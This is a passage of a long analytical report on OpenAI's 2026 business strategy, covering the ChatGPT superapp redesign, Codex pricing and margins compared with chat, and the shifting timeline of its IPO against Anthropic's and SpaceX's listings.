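The data-centre decisions fit the investor explanation best. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) described the pause as part of an effort to rein in spending "ahead of a highly anticipated public listing", though OpenAI did not mention a listing. The closure of Sora also fits this explanation. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) quoted the Journal, which called the closure one of several steps to refocus on business and coding before a possible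 IPO as early as the fourth quarter. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) added that users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and that closing Sora removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before an offering.

These are reasonable interpretations, but the journalists quote no named OpenAI executive saying that the listing drove the decision. I think the loss of Disney is only weak evidence against them. A company courting investors would hardly want to lose a famous one, but Disney's $1 billion was less than 1% of the $122 billion round that OpenAI closed a week later.

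OpenAI explained the superapp at length when it announced the $122 billion round, so in March it was most directly addressing private investors. It would have needed a convincing plan for them even if it had never intended to go public.

### Why the dates do not settle it

The closure of Sora shows how much the four explanations overlap. It left OpenAI with one fewer app, freed chips, let the company concentrate on the market where Anthropic was winning, and removed a source of losses and lawsuits. An executive could have supported it for any of these reasons, and different executives may well have had different ones. The reasons are also connected, because losing business customers to Anthropic reduces revenue, weak revenue makes computing harder to pay for, and investors care about all of this.

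The listing could have been a cause of the superapp plan reported in March, even though OpenAI announced its draft S-1 only in June. By January 30, seven weeks before the superapp report, the Journal had reported that OpenAI was holding informal talks with Wall Street banks and had hired finance executives to prepare for an IPO (Fortune, 2026).

The competitive pressure was at least as old. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in early December 2025, and that Lightcap said it would force OpenAI to "focus" as it faced stronger rivals in both AI models and business sales. These dates don't establish whether competition or the listing came first, because they are when reporters found out, and companies usually start thinking about an IPO long before anyone writes about it. All four pressures were present by March, so the order of events is consistent with any of them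 as the motive.

Microsoft was planning a similar app that would combine its chat assistant, its coding tool GitHub Copilot and its Cowork agent by the end of the summer, according to Nolan. Microsoft has been a listed company for decades, so it has shareholders to please but no IPO to prepare for, and it still saw reasons to combine these products. OpenAI would probably have merged its apps even without a listing in view, but it is much less clear that it would have turned down the same data centres.

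## Why Codex could earn more than chat

OpenAI can charge customers for the extra computing that agents use, which is enough to explain why its executives would have seen Codex as the more valuable product. It is much less clear that OpenAI keeps a larger share of what Codex users pay than of what chat users pay.

### From a free chat to a metered job

In December 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's push to list. About 11 in 12 users therefore had no subscription. But the Financial Times's sources said most Codex users were paying in June.

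The free version of Codex works as a sample. Free and Go users get it only in the desktop app and only with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, according to an October price guide from Morph, which sells software for coding agents. Someone who uses up the allowance can wait or subscribe. OpenAI has also begun selling credits to what its help page calls "a limited group of Free and Go users", who can now pay for agent work without a larger plan.

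Plus and Pro subscribers who buy credits can turn on automatic reload, and OpenAI then charges their card whenever their balance falls below a level they choose. Subscribers have few reasons to spend more than the monthly fee on ordinary chat.

Agents use up allowances quickly because a language model has no memory between steps, so the software around it has to resend the whole history of the job each time. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug, the request and the first files come to 10,000 tokens, and the job takes 20 steps. Each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 1,000 and the rest are file contents and test results. By the end, the model has read 1.15 million tokens and written 20,000. For a single chat reply to the same request and files, it would have read 10,000 tokens and written perhaps 1,000.

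Most of that text is repeated, so OpenAI can store ("cache") it and process it more cheaply. In this example, only 105,000 of the 1.15 million tokens are new.

### Current prices and limits

The November 2026 version of OpenAI's rate card for business plans lists prices in credits per million tokens. It does not give a credit's dollar value, but Morph worked out that the rates match OpenAI's API prices if one credit equals 4 cents. The last column below applies that conversion to the 20-step job.

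| Model | New input, credits per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Cost of the 20-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 | $0.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 25 | 1,250 | $3.10 |

The bug fix uses about 13 credits on GPT-6.1 Sol, within the 2 to 15 that OpenAI gives for a typical task. The single reply would use less than one credit at the same rates. Customers can also pay for speed. Fast mode doubles the credit price, and Ultrafast, which OpenAI offers only on its most expensive plans, multiplies it by six. With Ultrafast, the same bug fix on Astra would cost nearly $19.

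OpenAI estimates that Codex costs $100 to $200 per developer per month on average, with wide variation. That is five to ten times the price of Plus. At 51 cents a job, it covers about 190 to 390 jobs a month, or 9 to 19 each working day.

Subscribers pay the flat fees and have usage limits. In October a Plus subscriber could send 15 to 160 messages to GPT-6.1 Sol in five hours, or 5 to 45 to Astra, according to Morph's summary of OpenAI's pricing page. The ranges are wide because a user can ask for a one-line fix or for changes across dozens of files in a single message. OpenAI also sets weekly limits but does not publish them. Standard Business seats have the same allowance as Plus, while Pro plans and Premium seats have only the weekly limits. Enterprise customers on flexible pricing have no fixed limit and spend credits for what they use.

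If a subscriber reaches one of these limits in the middle of a job, Codex can finish that turn, subject to fair use, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. OpenAI then has to cover the cost of the extra computing.

OpenAI charges business customers for some chat use as well as for agents. Under credit pricing, they get unlimited use of Instant, the quick chat model, but a message to the stronger GPT-6 costs 10 credits, nearly as much as the whole 20-step job. Codex earns more per person mainly because a developer can give it hundreds of jobs a month, each with many steps, while people have time to read and answer only a limited number of chat messages.

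### Selling to whole teams

A company with 100 developers spending OpenAI's average would pay $120,000 to $240,000 a year for Codex, compared with $24,000 for 100 Standard seats billed annually. OpenAI has to persuade one buyer instead of 100, and that buyer can compare the bill with programmers' salaries. *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅 on Codex's sudden growth, argued that companies can also trace an agent's benefits more easily than a chatbot's, because an agent completes identifiable tasks.

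In April, OpenAI introduced the Codex-only seats with no monthly fee (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026), so a small team could try Codex on a few tasks and spend more if it worked. But OpenAI stopped offering new Codex-only seats on Business plans on June 24, and in August it launched the Premium seat, which has a fixed fee. It did not say why in its update. One possible reason is that smaller companies preferred a predictable bill.

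Unpredictable bills are a weakness of charging by use. 虎嗅 warned that they could push customers towards open-source alternatives, and Anthropic had already lost some business that way. Quartz (2026), citing a partial transcript that CNBC had reviewed, reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that people who had relied heavily on Claude Code "ended up with a very high bill" and began looking elsewhere. Taylor meant this as good news for Codex, but OpenAI's own customers could do the same. Employers can also cap what they spend. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which it meters like Codex, its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) promised administrators spending limits for workspaces, groups and individuals.

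### Advertising to the people who don't pay

Ads are OpenAI's other way to earn money from its 1.1 billion weekly users without subscriptions. If 1% of them subscribed to Plus, their fees would equal $2.40 a year for each non-subscriber. Ads that earned more than that per person would bring in more than the upgrades, and the new subscribers would also use more computing.

To earn $10 billion a year from ads, OpenAI would need about $9 a year from each non-subscriber. If each brought in $5 a year, to take a figure for illustration, it would take 240 of them to match the revenue from one developer who spends $100 a month on Codex.

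OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell which of these cases is closest. A spokesperson said in December that the advertising business was growing rapidly, but the statement carried by 凤凰网 included no figure. In August, Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*, citing Bloomberg, listed advertising as one of three sources of faster growth, after coding software and subscriptions, and called it "emerging".

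Agents also fit badly with ads, because people have little reason to watch the screen while an agent works alone for an hour. If OpenAI steers free users towards agents and few of them pay, its computing costs could rise while its advertising revenue falls. Anthropic has avoided this conflict by staying out of advertising. It promised in a Super Bowl campaign that Claude would remain free of ads, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*.

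### How many users, and how much money?

The June count of more than 5 million weekly users covered Codex alone, while later counts also include ChatGPT Work. The combined figure had passed 8 million by mid-July, Dong Jing reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍* ("Up 2.5-fold in a single week") on Wallstreetcn. By October it exceeded 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese account of how Sottiaux turned Codex around. Those totals include office workers who never write code. They also follow the July 9 launch of a desktop app that offered Codex to every ChatGPT user, including those on the free plan. The fact that most of the 5 million paid therefore doesn't show that most of the 40 million do.

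Separate revenue figures for Codex are missing. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credited Codex in its headline with a boost, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* put total revenue at about $5.7 billion, but neither gave Codex's share. In August 2026, 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* ("Is Codex Starting to Beat Claude Code?") noted that no public data showed how many Codex users became high-paying business customers.

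Based on what OpenAI had disclosed, Codex could have been earning anywhere from several hundred million dollars to several billion a year. If only half of its 5 million users in June paid, at $20 a month each, their fees would come to $600 million a year, and some of that would be for chat. If employers paid $200 a month for each of the 5 million, the total would be $12 billion, which is implausible because OpenAI was then earning only about $11 billion a year from all its business customers.

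### From 40% to 50% of revenue

Business customers accounted for roughly 40% of revenue in June, a share expected to reach 50% by the end of the year, but that figure does not separate out Codex revenue either.

Raising the business share of revenue from 40% to 50% is a large shift, because business revenue has to catch up with consumer revenue, which may itself be growing. For example, if OpenAI earns $40 from businesses and $60 from consumers, and consumer revenue stays flat, business revenue must grow 50% to match it. If consumer revenue grows 20%, to $72, business revenue must grow 80%.

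| Change in consumer revenue | Growth in business revenue needed for a 50% share | Change in total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 35% | 8% |
| No change | 50% | 20% |
| Grows 20% | 80% | 44% |
| Grows 25% | 88% | 50% |

If consumer revenue grows by a fraction *g*, business revenue has to grow by 1.5 × (1 + *g*) − 1 to meet the target. The target is easier to meet if consumer revenue falls, so the share alone is a poor measure of success.

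OpenAI reached the target early, without a fall in consumer revenue. Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference in November that businesses had supplied more than half of third-quarter revenue, which had risen about 50% to roughly $10 billion (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). That implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. If businesses supplied 40% of it, their spending rose 88%, from $2.7 billion to about $5 billion, while all other revenue grew by about 25%, as in the last row of the table. The 40% is rounded, and if the second-quarter share was 43%, business revenue grew about 74%.

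EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Brockman also said the enterprise business had doubled in the quarter. OpenAI's spokesperson later specified that this referred to annualised revenue. Annualised revenue can double between the start and end of a quarter while the quarter's total revenue grows less, so the two figures are compatible.

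Blake said the shift came from coding agents, ChatGPT Work and a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems right, because agent use grew quickly at the same time. But this explanation does not separate the effect of Codex from the effects of the other two, and a better model would have helped OpenAI sell API access even without Codex.

### More revenue can mean less profit

A customer who pays more is not necessarily more profitable. The figures in this table are invented and include computing as the only cost.

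| Hypothetical customer | Pays per month | Computing cost | Left over | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat subscriber on a flat fee | $20 | $5 | $15 | 75% |
| Codex subscriber on a flat fee, moderate use | $200 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Codex subscriber on a flat fee, heavy use | $200 | $190 | $10 | 5% |
| Company developer who pays by use | $200 | $120 | $80 | 40% |

The heavy Codex subscriber brings in ten times as much revenue as the chat subscriber but less profit. If that subscriber does 10% more work, the computing cost rises to $209 a month and the seller loses $9. If the company developer does 10% more, the bill rises to $220 and the computing cost to $132, leaving the seller $88. A seller of agents would therefore want to charge by use.

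The seller still earns a lower margin on the company developer than on the chat subscriber but makes more than five times as much profit, so a product can be well worth promoting even if it isn't "higher-margin".

Counting free users can reverse the comparison. Suppose there are 11 free users for every chat subscriber, and each free user costs OpenAI $1 a month. Together, the 12 bring in $20 and cost $16, so chat as a whole has a margin of 20%, half that of the company developer. Codex could therefore have a higher margin than chat as a whole but a lower margin than paid chat alone.

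### Is Codex really "higher-margin"?

OpenAI has published no margin for Codex or for chat, so outsiders can test the claim in the Financial Times subheading only indirectly.

OpenAI's prices give some reason to doubt that Codex could earn more than chat. The 10 credits that a business pays for one GPT-6 chat message would buy 40,000 tokens of output from the equivalent model in Codex. That is around 30,000 words, far more than most chat replies use, even when the model reasons at length. OpenAI therefore probably earns more per token from chat than from Codex when it charges for chat by the message. This applies only to customers on credit pricing, though, and their Instant messages are free.

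OpenAI's treatment of heavy subscribers supports the same conclusion. It dropped the five-hour limit in July and restored it for Plus in late August. According to Morph, Sottiaux said the limit spread out demand for computing and kept casual users from exhausting a week's allowance in one session. On September 10, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. When it reopened the plan, new customers got a lower allowance for the same price. OpenAI would have had little reason to turn these subscribers away if it had spare capacity and made a comfortable profit on each one. It may have run short of chips, but even then, the flat fee was too low to make serving these customers the best use of those chips.

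In a December 3 memo, Brockman told staff that greater efficiency would free computing for "revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). For a company short of chips, revenue per unit of computing matters more than revenue per user. In the invented table, each dollar of computing earns $4 from the chat subscriber, $1.67 from the company developer and $1.05 from the heavy Codex subscriber. Free chat earns nothing unless it carries ads.

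Falling prices also reduce OpenAI's revenue per coding job. Morph estimates that a large code restructuring job cost $2.40 on GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 90 cents on GPT-6 Sol by the autumn. Customers would have to run nearly three times as many of these jobs for OpenAI to earn the same revenue. The effect on margin depends on how far OpenAI's own costs fell, which it has not disclosed.

On this evidence, Codex brings in more revenue per user than chat, and it may well bring in more profit per business customer. No public evidence supports the claim that OpenAI keeps a larger share of each dollar from Codex than from chat.

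### Claude Code and the business-first strategy

Anthropic offers the closest comparison because it built its business around companies and coding, and its accounts are now public. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026 and calls it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. 字母榜 reported estimates from the data firm TickerTrends that put Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $14.3 billion in early July and $15.1 billion on August 10. Claude Code's growth had slowed to 5.2% over four weeks, while TickerTrends put Codex's at 20.8%. 字母榜 suggested that Claude Code had already won over the developers who were easiest to convert.

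Even at Anthropic, the coding agent accounts for a minority of revenue. Claude Code's share would be about 22%, based on Sacra's July estimate of a $65 billion total run rate. Much of the rest comes from companies that build Claude into their own products, including coding products. So even if OpenAI copied the Claude Code strategy successfully, Codex itself might supply only part of the gain.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue the way OpenAI was aiming to, by charging for usage. Sacra found from Anthropic's share registration that usage charges brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over a year supplied 74% of annual revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, at about $230 each. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much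 as a year earlier.

But selling agents to large businesses did not guarantee Anthropic a stable margin. Sacra's figures imply that computing and infrastructure took up about 72% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter, 48% in the second and 58% in the third. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47%, while these costs rose about 78%. Anthropic attributed the decline in its operating margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, and estimated that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Sacra cautions that the costs include more than serving customers, so they can't be used to calculate its gross margin.

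Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, against roughly $10 billion for OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from accounting. Futurum warned in June, in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, that Anthropic reports some sales gross, counting everything the customer pays even when a partner takes a cut. This makes its figures look larger than those of companies that report net.

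OpenAI also has little room to charge more than Anthropic. In September the two companies charged the same for their $20 and $100 individual plans and their team seats, and their most expensive models in Morph's comparison cost the same per token. In July, within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million agent users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, Dong reported.

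## The listing planned for 2026 and its move to 2027

OpenAI never publicly promised to list in 2026, and no report that gave a 2026 listing date named its source. An earlier report from the Ukrainian site Komersant, *OpenAI is preparing for a historic IPO* (2025), cited Reuters in October 2025 as saying that OpenAI expected to file with the SEC in the second half of 2026 and go public in 2027, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. The later move to 2027, which the press called a delay, was partly a return to that plan.

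### The dates in order

The table shows whether each date came from OpenAI, from a leaked remark to its staff or from an anonymous report. Leaked remarks are stronger evidence than anonymous reports because a named executive made them, but OpenAI did not choose to publish them.

| Date | Timing of the listing | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | None, but an IPO is the "most likely path" | Altman, in public |
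| October 2025 | File in late 2026, list in 2027 | Anonymous report |
| January 30, 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Anonymous report |
| March 17 | By the end of 2026 | Anonymous report |
| April | None | Friar, in an interview |
| May 20 | As early as September, or "in the fall" | Anonymous reports |
| June 8 | None; "it may be a while" | Company statement |
| June 10 | "Within the next year" | Altman to staff, leaked |
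| June 25 | Leaning towards 2027 | Anonymous report |
| August 19 | 2027, if not sooner | Friar to staff, leaked |
| November 5 | Ready for an IPO in 2027 | Brockman, in public |
| December 1 | First half of 2027 | Anonymous report |

OpenAI's executives either gave no date for the listing or gave one that allowed for 2027. Altman's June remark, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026), allowed for a listing as late as June 2027.

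The anonymous reports may have been right. OpenAI's plans may have changed several times, and its lawyers would have wanted executives to say little. But the 2026 dates were what some people inside or close to the company hoped for at a particular moment, and a reader in June could not tell how firm those hopes were.

Before May, most reports put the listing at the end of 2026. In January, Fortune described OpenAI as "racing toward" a fourth-quarter offering, citing the Wall Street Journal, and in March PYMNTS relayed a similar date from CNBC. In April, Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, a Bloomberg opinion column, put the OpenAI and Anthropic listings in late 2026 or early 2027. That month, Friar declined to give the Associated Press a timeline but said "I want us to be ready". She gave two reasons for listing: public markets are much bigger than private ones,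 and being public is a "credentializing moment" because outsiders check the accounts.

### Where the September date came from

On June 7, the day of the Financial Times story, the Russian outlet Moskva 24 reported in *OpenAI планирует крупнейшее обновление ChatGPT к сентябрю* (2026) that OpenAI's management was counting on going public as early as September. The headline, which means "OpenAI plans the biggest ChatGPT update by September", also linked the redesign to that month. Criddle had written that the first changes would arrive within weeks.

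Other Russian outlets retelling the same story did not mention September. Life.ru and the state broadcaster's site Vesti both put the IPO in the second half of 2026, and Vesti wrote that it "will take place" then, as if OpenAI had already decided. Criddle wrote "this year", and Goria wrote "later this year". "The second half of 2026", "this year" and "later this year" mean nearly the same thing here, because a company that had not yet filed publicly by June 7 could hardly have listed before July. September is much more specific, and Moskva 24 must have taken it from another source.

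The likely origin is a group of English-language reports from May 20. The Wall Street Journal was first, and Capital Brief's *OpenAI preparing imminent IPO filing eyeing September debut with GS, MS leading* noted that the Financial Times also gave September, citing unnamed sources. The other outlets worded the claim in different ways:

- In Shetti and Biswas (2026), in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, one source told Reuters that OpenAI was "aiming to go public as early as September".
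- In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026), one person said that OpenAI was targeting a debut "sometime in the fall" and that the exact timing of the filing was uncertain.
- For the New York Times, Isaac and Metz, in *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, spoke to two people and wrote that an IPO could come as soon as September if OpenAI filed soon. The timing of any filing was still "in flux", and OpenAI was watching the stock market closely.
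- Quartz (2026) cited TechCrunch for the claim that Altman hoped OpenAI would be ready to list by September.

The Journal, the Financial Times and Reuters described September as a target, while the New York Times described it as a conditional possibility. Nobody reported a decision. "As early as September" gives only the earliest date, so a company that said this in May could list in November without being late.

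Moskva 24's version is closest to TechCrunch's, since both describe what management hoped for. But being *ready* to list by September is a weaker aim than listing in September, because a company with a finished draft can still wait to list.

The number of outlets may also make the date look better supported than it was. Reuters and Bloomberg each cited one person and the New York Times cited two, and these could have been the same people. Newspapers that publish the same plan within hours of each other have often talked to the same small group of bankers, lawyers and executives.

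A September listing would have been fast. Anthropic took 171 days to get from its public notice on June 1 to its first day of trading on November 19. At the same pace, OpenAI would have started trading around November 26. To trade by the end of September, it would have had to list within 114 days of its notice. It may have had a head start of a couple of weeks, because it announced its draft after submitting it. Still, the fourth-quarter dates from January and March look more realistic in hindsight than the September date that made headlines in May.

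OpenAI had several reasons to hurry. On May 18, two days before the reports, a jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk had wanted to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and few investors would have bought shares while a court might still do that. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Is Laying Groundwork For A $1 Trillion September IPO*, Altman had also been pushing to go public before Anthropic. And OpenAI needed more money than private investors could easily supply every year. It planned to spend $600 billion on chips and data centres over five years, an average of $120 billion a year, so its record $122 billion funding round would cover about one year.

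In response to the Journal's story, a spokesperson said only that the company regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options" and was focused on execution.

### The statement of June 8

OpenAI published its only formal statement about the listing, a few sentences long, on June 8, the day after the Financial Times story. The company said it had "recently" submitted a confidential S-1 and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. It said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", because some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company, but that the draft gave it the option of going public sooner.

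OpenAI's explanation for the statement, that the news was about to leak anyway, is believable given how much had leaked already. Newspapers had been predicting the filing since May 20, and some had expected it as early as May 22. There is little evidence that the statement was a response to the Financial Times.

The statement made a 2026 listing seem less certain than Criddle's phrase "a planned listing this year" had suggested. The two were compatible, since a company can plan a listing without having fixed the date. Il Sole 24 Ore had reported at about the same time that Altman said OpenAI was not focused on timing and would list when it made sense.

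The sources who talked to reporters were still more definite than the company. On the same day as the statement, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) repeated that people familiar with the matter expected a listing as soon as the fall, but warned that the plan could change. It named the banks as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and Capital Brief added the law firm Cooley. OpenAI named none of these firms. It published its notice under Rule 135 of the Securities Act, which does not let a company name the underwriters but does let it give the expected timing of an offering, so OpenAI could have said when it expected to list.

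OpenAI did not say what would be easier to do as a private company. One possibility is a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from a company's employees. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working towards one. Employees who hold valuable shares they cannot sell often press for an IPO, so giving them another way to sell would let OpenAI wait longer.

The redesign itself could be another reason for the delay. Moving a billion people from chat towards agents could easily hurt results for a quarter or two, which is easier to bear without public shareholders. OpenAI did not say it considered this. If it did, the redesign was a reason to postpone the listing, which is almost the opposite of the usual account that the redesign was meant to support it.

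### Anthropic and SpaceX

OpenAI was the last of three large AI companies to announce its plans. Anthropic had disclosed its own draft a week earlier, on June 1. The third was SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had merged with his AI business, xAI. SpaceX was already pitching to investors when OpenAI made its announcement, and it listed in June. RTTNews reported that it offered about 556 million shares at $135 each, or roughly $75 billion, and called it the largest stock market debut in history. Goldman Sachs, one of OpenAI's banks, was also to lead the SpaceX sale.

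Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI at $852 billion, below Anthropic at $965 billion and SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion. In the Associated Press's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said that the filing came at a "precarious moment", given the competition from Google and Anthropic, but that OpenAI had few other places to find the capital it needed.

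Three offerings of this size in about six months would have been a lot for the market to absorb. OpenAI would raise at least $60 billion, according to the October 2025 report. Adding SpaceX's $75 billion and Anthropic's eventual $81 billion brings the total to at least $216 billion. A fund manager who had just bought a large position in one unprofitable AI company might hesitate before buying another. This gave OpenAI a reason to list first, as Altman reportedly wanted, and, once it no longer could, to leave a gap after the other offerings.

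### Why OpenAI moved towards 2027

On June 25, less than three weeks after the statement, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing. iMasters' *OpenAI adia IPO bilionário e coloca o Codex no centro da disputa* (2026), a retelling on a Brazilian site for software developers, attributed the news to three people involved in the deliberations. Its headline said that OpenAI "postpones" its IPO, but the article said only that the company was considering a postponement.

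OpenAI's advisers had argued for waiting, and Altman was reportedly insisting on a valuation of $1 trillion. That was 17% above the $852 billion private investors agreed to in March, and would have put OpenAI back ahead of Anthropic.

A $1 trillion valuation would make less difference to OpenAI's finances than it might seem. To raise $60 billion, the company would have to sell about 7% of itself at a valuation of $852 billion, or 6% at $1 trillion. The difference is worth around $10 billion to existing shareholders, which is only a month's planned spending on infrastructure. If Altman did make $1 trillion a condition, I suspect the comparison with Anthropic mattered as much as the financial benefit.

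Altman had given staff a different reason on June 10. He told them that filing early "gives us optionality" and that the faster a "potential RSI takeoff" seemed likely to be, the better it might be to delay, according to a report by The Information quoted on AskFuzz, a minor site. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. He may have meant that if OpenAI's technology was about to improve very quickly, the company would soon be worth far more, so it would be selling shares too cheaply now. It would also be hard to write a prospectus during such a change that was still accurate a month later.

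His reasoning has held up better than one might have expected in June, because progress in AI sped up in the second half of 2026 and some of the most striking results came from OpenAI's own models. It does sound self-serving, since any chief executive who wants to wait can say that the company is about to become more valuable.

Weak results are a less flattering explanation for the delay. Quartz reported in May that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and user growth, and that Friar had warned colleagues that slow revenue growth could limit the company's ability to meet its data-centre commitments. A public filing would have allowed a detailed comparison with Anthropic, which was growing faster at the time. Two or three more quarters of growth would give OpenAI stronger results to show investors. None of the sources explicitly gives this as OpenAI's reason for waiting, but it fits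 the dates and the advice a cautious adviser would be expected to give.

Over the summer, Friar credited new products for OpenAI's growth and later linked the timing of the listing to that growth. On July 29, she and Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told a staff meeting that the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex were driving the company's momentum, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (2026). She told another staff meeting on August 19 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reported. According to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026), the listing could come earlier if growth continued. Dina also noted that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue while OpenAI's losses were widening.

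In August, "if not sooner" was still a real possibility. Anthropic later took 24 days from its public filing to its first day of trading, so OpenAI could still have listed in the fourth quarter if its draft was in good shape. A September listing was effectively out of reach because OpenAI would have had to publish its accounts within about two and a half weeks.

Brockman was the first OpenAI executive to publicly give a year for the listing. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026) reported on November 5 that he had told CNBC the company was ready for an IPO in 2027, which does not mean it had decided to hold one.

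Blake reported in November that OpenAI's valuation was nearing $1.4 trillion, well above the $1 trillion that Altman had reportedly insisted on. OpenAI still did not try to list before the end of the year. Either the valuation had never been the main obstacle, or the company had stopped preparing for a 2026 listing and could not restart in time. Raising private money at that valuation also made a listing less urgent.

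Anthropic listed on November 19, after selling its shares above the expected price range. Altman had reportedly wanted OpenAI to list first, but OpenAI had now learned, without taking the risk itself, that investors would pay more than the banks expected for a similar company. On December 1, OpenAI was reported to be aiming for the first half of 2027. Anthropic's reception may have encouraged it to choose the earlier half of the year, though nobody has shown this.

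### What the delay means for the redesign

OpenAI went ahead with the July 9 launch two weeks after the New York Times reported that the listing was likely to slip. If the company had rebuilt ChatGPT to meet a September deadline, it might have slowed down once the deadline moved.

This is only weak evidence that the listing didn't matter. By late June the work must have been nearly finished, and OpenAI had no reason to hold it back because its IPO was a few months further away. A company that needed revenue with or without a listing would have launched in July, and so would one preparing to list in 2027. OpenAI's behaviour could have distinguished the two explanations only if it had dropped the listing altogether and then either kept or abandoned the redesign.

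In September, the month when the IPO was supposedly planned, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A company trying to show the highest possible revenue before an autumn listing would have been very reluctant to do that. But OpenAI was short of chips and already knew it had until 2027, so the pause is evidence against a rush in September 2026, not against a slower effort to prepare.

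Friar's remarks in the summer, as Dina reported them, suggest that the listing date depended on growth, which came partly from Codex and ChatGPT Work. The redesign would then have helped determine when OpenAI could list, as a means of listing sooner. In the usual account, OpenAI set the date first and then changed ChatGPT to be ready for it.

The accounting rules also count against the idea that OpenAI was improving its figures for a September listing. The latest accounts in a US prospectus generally cannot be more than about four and a half months old when the SEC declares the registration effective. For an IPO in late September 2026, OpenAI would have needed accounts up to the end of June. The redesigned product came out on July 9, so those accounts would have included none of its revenue. OpenAI could still have described the superapp to investors and perhaps given some early user numbers.

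A fourth-quarter listing would have been a little better, since OpenAI could have included results for the three months to September, as Anthropic did in its registration. The 2027 date makes a much larger difference, because after mid-February a company going public for the first time has to include audited accounts for the whole previous year. OpenAI's prospectus would then contain almost six months of results from after the launch, enough for investors to judge whether the redesign had raised revenue and what it had cost.

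## What OpenAI launched in July 2026

On July 9, 2026, a month after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and a new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows. The desktop app is essentially the Codex app under a new name, and it combines ordinary chat, ChatGPT Work, Codex and a web browser. Existing Codex users received it as a routine update. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work agent, GPT-5.6 models now available*, it still looked like Codex and let them keep the Codex icon.

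OpenAI renamed the previous desktop app ChatGPT Classic. According to a help page quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026), Classic would still get new models and security fixes, but new agent features might come only to the new app. OpenAI also planned to retire its Atlas browser. Someone who worked on Atlas gave August 9 as the target date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

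ChatGPT Work runs on the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released the same day. Engadget reported that the Trump administration had temporarily delayed the models. That delay probably helped determine the launch date, so the date is poor evidence of any link to the IPO timetable.

### How the launch compared with the June report

| Criddle's report in June | The product on July 9 |
|---|---|
| A superapp combining coding tools and agents | A desktop app with Chat, Work, Codex and a browser |
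| First changes on the website and mobile apps within weeks | Work began to reach both on July 9, but neither had a Codex mode |
| More prominence for Codex | The Codex app became the ChatGPT desktop app |
| Prompts that direct users to image generation, Canva and Booking.com | Suggestions for relevant plugins, with examples such as Slack, Google Drive and Salesforce |
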